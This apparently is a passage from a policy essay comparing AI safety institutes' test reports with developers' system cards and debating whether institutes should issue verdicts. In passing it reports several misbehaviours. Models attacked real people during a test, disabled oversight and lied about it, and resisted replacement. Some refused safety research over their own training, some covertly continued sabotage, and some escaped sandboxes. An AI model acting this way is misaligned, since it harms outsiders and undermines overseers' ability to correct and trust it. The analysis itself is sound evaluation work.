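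The second problem affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Its successors considered this much more often and attacked far less. The fall in attacks from 60% to almost nothing could mean that Anthropic fixed the behaviour, or that the new models recognise this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which.

The July incident allows a rough check of the simulation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 real runs and Sol in 1 of 35, and Mythos 5's rate was also much higher than Sol's in the simulation. UK AISI designed the simulation after the incident and based it partly on those events, so the matching order wasn't a blind prediction. The real and simulated rates can't be compared, because the situations differed and the real count included any unsanctioned action against outsiders.

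The incident also weakens the excuse that a model attacked only because it thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 said its victims in July were not real, but they were real people. OpenAI has found that in 0.76% of its internal, non-test traffic, models stated that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

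That seems right for deciding what to guard against. A simulated attack shows that a model may try the same thing when a task is hard and its limits are vague, which is enough reason to restrict an agent's access before giving it such work. But a simulated attack gives no usable estimate of how often this will happen to customers. By August, UK AISI had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

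## How the institutes' reports compare with the developers' system cards

A system card is the developer's report on a model. It usually comes out on release day and covers the model's abilities, the company's safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model. The institutes have tested many of the same models, so in a few cases readers can compare an institute's account of a model with the developer's.

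### Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In its October 2024 addendum, Anthropic mentioned the joint test twice in almost identical sentences and gave none of the results, although the institutes had shared their first findings before the release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each requiring stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic itself judged that the upgraded Claude did not need ASL-3 safeguards "at this time". It described the supporting evidence only in words, saying that the model had improved at knowledge and skills related to weapons of mass destruction, at some types of hacking task and at software engineering. The addendum has dozens of scores for mathematics, coding and reading charts, but none for biology or hacking.

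The institutes published scores with standard errors and named the rival models, but drew no conclusion. Their results make Anthropic's statement that it saw "stronger capabilities across all domains" look less dramatic, since the upgraded model did no better than the June version on the American institute's hacking tasks. The institutes also compared the upgraded model with o1-preview, whereas Anthropic left the o1 family out of its comparisons because those models do so much computation before they answer.

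The two documents differ most on safeguards. Anthropic tested refusals on real conversations from a dataset called WildChat. The upgraded model failed to refuse 10.8% of the toxic requests, up from 3.6% for the June version, but it wrongly refused only about half as many harmless requests. Anthropic's addendum reports how the model handled plain requests for something harmful, but gives no success rates for jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into complying. The institutes found that existing jailbreaks usually worked.

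### o1

In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote that the institutes' tests were "not included in this report" and gave no reason. It did summarise the work of two other outside testers, including unflattering results. When Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, strongly pushed o1 towards a goal that conflicted with its developers' aims, in 5% of cases the model tried to switch off what it believed was an oversight mechanism. When Apollo later questioned it about such actions, it denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. OpenAI therefore probably didn't omit the institutes' results just to avoid bad news. The institutes may have wanted to publish first, or may not have finished.

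OpenAI rated o1 in four categories on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its policy allowed it to release a model only if the model rated medium or below with safeguards in place. The model got medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and autonomy.

The low rating for hacking was based on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks. With up to 12 attempts per task, o1 solved 13% of the professional-level tasks and o1-preview solved 16%. On university-level tasks, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview solved 25%. US AISI found that o1 did better than o1-preview on Cybench, whose tasks also come from professional-level competitions.

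The tasks, scaffolds and versions of o1 differed, so neither result refutes the other. OpenAI picked tasks that required non-trivial attacks, which probably lowered all the scores in its tests. It attributed o1's lower scores mostly to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The institutes adapted their set-up to o1's trouble with tools, which may be why o1 did better in their tests. METR also had trouble with tools, and thought about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious.

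OpenAI acknowledged that its tests gave a lower bound on risk, which is weak support for a rating of "low". The Cybench result in the institutes' report gives more reason to doubt that rating, although it doesn't prove that "medium" would have been right.

OpenAI drew much firmer conclusions about biology than the institutes did. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not enable non-experts to create one because they would lack laboratory skills. US AISI published scores on biology questions and said it was uncertain what they meant for real-world risk. Only OpenAI published results on o1's safeguards, since the institutes had dropped those tests. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, for example, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o.

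### UK AISI's own words in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduces a summary that UK AISI wrote. The only visible edits are square brackets where the text refers to the version tested. Anthropic still decided whether to publish the summary and what text to put around it.

UK AISI got access to an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, and Anthropic dated the system card September, so it had at most eight days for testing and writing. UK AISI examined what the model did when it discovered or was told that it would be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. It also remarked 16.6% of the time, without prompting, that it was in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. UK AISI warned that these figures compare models in artificial situations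 and don't indicate how often the models would behave this way in normal use.

The second finding makes the first less reassuring. In a summary on the next page of the card, Apollo said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured. Anthropic was more confident, arguing that the model's awareness of tests did not undermine the evidence of its safety, partly because the model had behaved similarly in pilot use. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the outside testers' doubts so close to its own more favourable reading.

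Two months later, UK AISI published more about the same model in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which reported that none of three Claude models sabotaged safety research. But Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do some of this research, citing concerns such as being involved in their own training. UK AISI's text in the system card doesn't mention these refusals. UK AISI had called its work for the system card preliminary, so it probably hadn't run the relevant tests yet.

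### An unnamed tester of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes more results from outside evaluators, but they are harder to trace. Anthropic named METR, Epoch AI and Andon Labs but credited other findings only to "additional external partners". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

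The Mythos Preview system card doesn't name the group that tested the model's hacking ability, but it was almost certainly UK AISI. In both the system card and UK AISI's report, Mythos Preview is the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, and it fails on a second simulation, of industrial systems. The caveats in the two documents are also nearly the same.

In its system card, Anthropic left out most of the numbers that UK AISI published. It said that the model had "solved" the range, but not that seven of ten attempts had failed. It also said an expert would need more than 10 hours, while UK AISI estimated 20.

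The conclusions also differ slightly. According to the card, the model could conduct "autonomous end-to-end cyber-attacks" on small, weakly defended company networks. UK AISI limited its conclusion to cases in which the attacker already had access to the network, and gaining access can be a large part of an attack. In this case, the developer's version made the model look more dangerous than the institute's did. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, largely because of its hacking abilities, so it had little reason to play them down.

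The card also contains a hacking result that is not in UK AISI's post. The tester checked whether the model could break out of a sandbox. The model was very good at escaping through known weaknesses or faulty settings, but found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. UK AISI had released a benchmark for this kind of test two weeks before the card, which is further evidence that UK AISI was the tester.

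The most worrying findings in the card's account of outside tests concern sabotage of safety research. UK AISI has confirmed that it tested early versions of the model for such sabotage. When the sabotage had already begun, the first version of Mythos Preview continued it in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output didn't match its written reasoning, which implies that it was acting covertly. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 5%. Anthropic said it was disappointed but believed the weakness was fairly narrow.

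In another test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find those four. This could be important evidence about AI's ability to do research, but outsiders can't identify the tester with confidence, so they don't know whom to ask about it.

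OpenAI has been more open about who did the testing. Its 2026 system cards name the institutes and include findings such as UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and the opinion of CAISI's specialists on GPT-5.5. Readers now depend mainly on such cards for CAISI's findings on American models, and can't see what the developers left out.

### The two kinds of document side by side

The table compares the developers' cards and the institutes' reports on upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Mythos Preview.

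| | Developers' system cards | Institutes' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | On the day of release or announcement | Four weeks later for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 days for o1, about two weeks or less for Mythos Preview |
| Domains | Broad, including refusals, hacking, weapons and autonomy | Biology, hacking, software and AI development in 2024; hacking for Mythos Preview |
| Biology detail | No scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; several kinds of test for o1 and Mythos Preview | US scores for the two 2024 models; UK findings withheld |
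| Named comparison models | Mostly the company's own earlier models in tests of dangerous abilities | The company's earlier models and rivals |
| Uncertainty shown | Error margins for some of the company's tests, but not for summaries of outside hacking tests | Standard errors in 2024; numbers of attempts and ranges for Mythos Preview |
| Safeguard results | Refusals for all three; jailbreak results for o1 | Jailbreak results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only |
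| Risk rating | ASL-3 not required; medium for o1; catastrophic risks "low" for Mythos Preview | None |
| Release decision | General release for the first two, restricted access for Mythos Preview | None |

### Developers decide, institutes measure

The last two rows reflect the different roles of institutes and developers. UK AISI described its mission in 2024 as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of the safety of AI systems. Developers set thresholds in their own policies, compare test results with them, and decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

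Anthropic, for example, gave Sonnet 4.5 two long virology tasks that covered getting hold of a virus, designing it and making it. A score below 50% would help rule out the level of danger that calls for ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80% would be evidence of it. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% on one task and 88% on the other.

Even so, Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. Its policy uses the thresholds as a guide and leaves the judgement to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who weigh all the evidence. They couldn't rule out the danger, so Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

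Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview from general release. The company restricted the model for other reasons, mainly its ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic wrote that it had considered outside test results in its overall risk assessment, but did not explain how much weight it gave them.

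The advantage of this arrangement is that the company has to give public reasons for its decision. The weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. An institute can check the measurements in its report, but the company still sets the threshold and makes the final judgement.

### Did the tests change any products?

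The clearest cases of institute testing leading to changes concern safeguards. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, though the institute couldn't verify the result. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its jailbreak defences to attack. According to Ticong, it also gave the testers internal security information and data from the filters, and used their findings to change its defences. Ticong points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK testers before release, and so lost UK AISI's help while such changes were still possible.

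In November 2025, UK AISI reported that two Claude models frequently refused to do safety research. By April 2026, the outside testers of Mythos Preview were checking for this behaviour and found almost none. UK AISI's finding may have prompted a change in training, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators. Casper and his co-authors counted 179 findings of significant risk in identifiable models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding.

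The 86% is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't verify a response, but much weaker evidence about how often companies responded. A company that fixed a flaw without mentioning the tester would count as not having responded. The review could only trace responses to findings about identifiable models or developers, so UK AISI's colour-coded results of May 2024 would not qualify. If an institute reported a flaw privately and the developer fixed it before release, there might be no published finding to count. The 86% also covers every kind of evaluator, so the figure for the institutes alone could be quite different.

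The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is harsher, arguing that outside testing makes sense only if the law forbids companies from deploying dangerous systems. Its author believes that no model has ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained" before deployment because of an outside evaluation.

The institutes' findings have mostly lacked legal force. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings it could trace, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Anthropic did strengthen its defences after the institutes attacked them, but the companies made such changes voluntarily.

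### Which document is more useful?

The system card is the best place to start for someone deciding whether to use a new model. It is available immediately, covers more subjects than the institutes' reports, and explains the release decision, which they do not. The institutes' reports are usually better for comparing rival models' hacking abilities, because the institutes test named models from several companies on the same tasks and state how many attempts each model had.

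Which document is more informative about safeguards depends on who attacked the model. The institutes' report is far more informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while only OpenAI's system card has safeguard results for o1. There is good reason not to rely on refusal rates measured without jailbreaks, because simple attacks defeated every model they were used on in the May 2024 tests.

Reading an institute's report alongside the developer's system card is most useful when their findings differ. OpenAI and US AISI ranked o1 and o1-preview in opposite orders on hacking, and OpenAI and UK AISI later reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. In each case, reading only one document would have made the answer look more certain than it was. System cards can also become outdated. The Decoder reported that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview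 had completed the range that the system card had cited as a limit on the model's abilities.

Neither document contains much information about nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic doesn't test its models for these risks itself and relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. To protect secret information, the agency gives Anthropic only general guidance and high-level results, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

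## Why the reports give no pass, fail or risk rating

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers on the first page of their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They repeated the warning a month later in their report on o1. Both institutes have published sharper findings since then, but they still don't pass or fail models or rate their risk.

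UK AISI had adopted this position by February 2024, three months before it published its first technical results. In a statement on evaluations that month, it wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It also did not vouch for the accuracy of its feedback to developers. The policy rules out failing a system as well as passing it. When the colour-coded results came out that May, Computer Weekly noted that UK AISI had not formally designated any system "safe" or "unsafe".

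UK AISI took a similar position in October 2026, after models had attacked outsiders during its own tests. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. But it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, and wanted to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

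### How the caution reads

The main conclusions of 2024 compared new models with existing ones, such as the finding that o1 was largely on par with the reference models. US AISI and UK AISI explained that several similar models already existed, and that models the public had used for months gave a point of reference for real-world impact. This makes sense for a single release, because releasing a model that is no better at hacking than one anybody can already buy probably adds little danger.

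Comparing a new model with an earlier one works less well over a series of releases. Suppose each new model scores five points higher than the last. Every report could fairly call the new model comparable to its predecessor, yet after eight releases the score would have risen by 40 points. A relative result also can't show whether the reference model was already dangerous.

The institutes added that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", even though the report's headline conclusion was a comparison. The caveat discourages readers from using the scores to choose a product.

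The reports also introduce the tests with paragraphs on dual use. On biology, the institutes wrote that help with pathogens could lead to life-saving treatments or to malicious acts. In the o1 report, they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws help attackers but also help developers fix their products, and that the balance depends partly on factors outside the model. These points are true of any capable model, so they don't help a reader judge the one tested.

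The institutes also called their findings on both models preliminary. They planned longer tests after release but don't appear to have published a final report on either model. The word doesn't help readers tell which results are less reliable, because UK AISI had already described its evaluations in general as preliminary in February 2024. It was more informative in the assessment of Kimi K3, where the institutes tied it to a specific shortage of tests.

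### Stated and inferred reasons

The institutes have given several reasons for their caution, while others are inferences from their situation.

| Possible reason | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| Tests cover only some dangers | Both institutes |
| Tests may miss abilities | Both institutes |
| No agreed standards or thresholds | UK AISI |
| The institute is not a regulator | UK AISI |
| Details could help attackers | UK AISI, as a reason to withhold details of tests |
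| Companies could use a pass as an endorsement | An inference, though both institutes disclaim any endorsement |
| Companies could withdraw access | An inference from the voluntary system |

### A pass needs more evidence than a fail

A successful attack proves an ability, but an attack may fail only because the set-up was weak. In October 2024, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out anything close to a model's full abilities. It thought the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to serve as certification.

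Rare behaviour is even harder to rule out. If testers see no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs, they would need about three million runs with no misbehaviour. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the test.

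A pass would also have to cover every serious danger, whereas one bad enough failure could justify a fail. The 2024 joint reports covered four areas for Claude and three for o1. The institutes wrote that judging the size and probability of the risks would require considering a range of factors they hadn't examined.

These are strong arguments against declaring a model safe but much weaker ones against declaring that it has failed. Existing jailbreaks usually worked on the upgraded Claude, and better testing could only have made that result look worse. But the institutes lacked a standard for how much resistance to attack is enough.

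### Who should set the thresholds?

In October 2024, UK AISI wrote that it had begun to identify "capability thresholds", abilities that indicate a potentially severe risk and should trigger action. It planned to link each threshold to a set of tests and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. Governments had encouraged this work at the Seoul summit that May, where 27 countries and the European Union recognised their role in setting thresholds.

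*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is that the framework has no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.

Immature science can't fully explain this gap, because developers have used the same science to write their own thresholds. Setting a threshold also requires a value judgement. Testers can estimate how much a model helps a novice plan an attack, but experiments can't determine how much help society should accept in exchange for the model's benefits. The committee wrote that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament.

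This is a good reason for the institute not to set the limits by itself. It could still test a model against limits that ministers have set, or check whether a developer has applied its own threshold correctly.

### Power and access

UK AISI described itself in February 2024 as a "secondary check" rather than a regulator. This explains why its reports aren't binding, but it is a weak reason for not giving an opinion, since an organisation can call a release unwise without having the power to stop it.

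A more plausible reason, although the institutes don't give it, is that they depend on the companies' cooperation. A public fail could cost a company a lot of money, and the company could respond by refusing the next test.

Events in September 2026 showed how easily an institute can lose access to models. Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, so this was the company's second refusal within a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

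UK AISI had not given any model a failing verdict, but this didn't protect its access. Avoiding verdicts at best preserves the companies' goodwill, and in this case the pressure came from the American government.

The institutes don't depend on developers for access to Chinese open-weight models, so their reports on these models help test whether fear of losing access explains the lack of verdicts. CAISI was blunter about these models, and put "shortcomings and risks" in the title of its first DeepSeek evaluation, but it still gave no pass, fail or risk rating. This suggests that fear of losing access affects the tone of the reports and the choice of what to publish more than whether they give a verdict. CAISI's interest in promoting American models may also explain some of the bluntness.

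### Endorsement and secrecy

The institutes wrote in both joint reports that their comparisons did not endorse any system, and that naming a product did not mean NIST or the British department recommended it. It is reasonable to worry that companies would advertise a pass, though the institutes didn't say they feared this. According to Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders*, buyers may at first have seen the institute as reassurance about which models had been through government testing. The article warns that organisations still have to check for themselves that a model works as intended.

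Withholding a verdict only partly solves this problem. A company can still tell customers that a government institute tested its model without saying what the institute found, as Anthropic did in October 2024 (though it had no published report to cite at the time). A clear statement of the findings might mislead buyers less than the mention of a test alone.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks or test questions about viruses, but a poor reason to withhold a verdict. A one-word verdict would help an attacker less than a table of scores, and the institutes have often published the scores without a verdict. Secrecy is more of a problem when an institute has to explain its verdict. UK AISI wrote that linking test results to real harm often requires sensitive information about threat actors and their methods. If it failed a model because of such information, outsiders couldn't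 check whether the decision was fair.

### Where the institutes have been more direct

UK AISI has drawn plainer conclusions in its 2026 reports. It declined to compare models or developers in its Trends Report of December 2025, but in July 2026 it placed two named Chinese models four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, a comparison it now features on its home page. It has also drawn a conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to attack company networks without relying on a comparison with other models.

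The institute has also been direct about behaviour. In October it wrote that Mythos 5 "pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack" and described the events as alignment failures. An adverse finding would have been hard to avoid, since the agent had targeted real people and the institute had to account for its own part in the incident.

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, the institute couldn't honestly certify a much more powerful model as safe, even if the model did well on every test.

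These statements are adverse findings or rankings, as one would expect if failures are easier to establish than safety. But UK AISI did not say that Anthropic should withdraw Mythos 5 or that GPT-5.5 was unfit for general sale.

### Does this leave policymakers guessing?

The case of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows why critics want the reports to reach a conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model did not need stronger safeguards, while the Center for AI Policy thought that similar results in other industries would lead to a recall. The joint report contained many relevant scores but would have given a minister little help in choosing between these views.

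In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute compared the British system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for testing its own drugs and the regulator can't refuse approval. It called this "testing without teeth". Drug regulators can't prove that a medicine will never cause harm either, but they still decide whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use. The analogy is weaker for general-purpose models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute partly acknowledged, because regulators know much more about how people will use a drug than about how they will use a model.

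One reply is that governments get more information than the public does. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in April 2026, describes UK AISI's role as building evidence, informing government decisions and suggesting safety measures to companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that its findings feed into work with national security partners and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Ministers can therefore ask the testers what they think, while members of Parliament and customers usually have to rely on the published text.

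Another argument against a clear verdict is that it would suggest more agreement than exists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that there is no consensus on which risks are most pressing, and that there is major uncertainty about how best to evaluate future systems and what the law should require. Shared methods are also new. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

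These replies justify caution about a simple pass or fail, but not leaving out a conclusion altogether, because testers can state a judgement and how confident they are in it. UK AISI did this in the technical report on Claude when it wrote that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined actors. A policymaker can act on that judgement without mistaking it for a decision about release.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic

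METR published a fuller judgement in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

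A rating of "low" would be less useful by itself because it would leave out the reasoning. The conclusion depends on the models' limits, so it would no longer hold once a much more capable model arrived, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. The rating would also leave out that METR agreed with the conclusion but had a poor opinion of much of the evidence.

METR has no legal power over Anthropic, so a lack of legal power can't be what stops the institutes from making similar judgements. METR's task was easier in one respect, because Anthropic had already made a claim about risk and METR only had to judge whether the evidence supported it. METR also relied on Anthropic for the unpublished examples, so its approach still depends on voluntary access. A government institute's opinion would probably affect sales and share prices more than METR's, which is a reason for the institute to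 be more careful.

### Proposals for a power to block models

Three major proposals from members of the US Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. Anthropic had circulated its own narrower bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

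| Proposal | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Refuse the approval that developers would need before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block dangerous models, place evaluators inside companies and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
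| Anthropic's draft | Block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The proposals differ most in how they handle unclear evidence, which will be the usual case. The MONITOR Act would make a developer wait for approval, so uncertainty could delay a harmless model, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court, so uncertainty would favour release. Test scores alone would rarely prove an imminent catastrophe, so the power to block models under Anthropic's draft might change little unless a model had already caused serious trouble.

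It also matters whether the same people set the standard and apply it. Liu raised this objection to Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists article. When a model crosses that order's threshold, the government only asks for early access, so the objection would be stronger if the same official could also block a release.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants to turn UK AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Commons committee also listed the institute's lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps, but it wanted the government to make the final decisions about risk. Companies may show their weaknesses more freely to an institute that can't ban their products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more modest change, in which UK AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms. The national accreditation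 service would certify the firms that met them, so buyers would know which testers to trust, though the certification wouldn't cover the models themselves.

The government has moved away from giving the institute such powers. It once promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for UK AISI, though that footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

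On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The White House's request in September gives this argument some support. If British law had required UK AISI to test models before they were sold in Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to choose between going against the White House and delaying their British releases.
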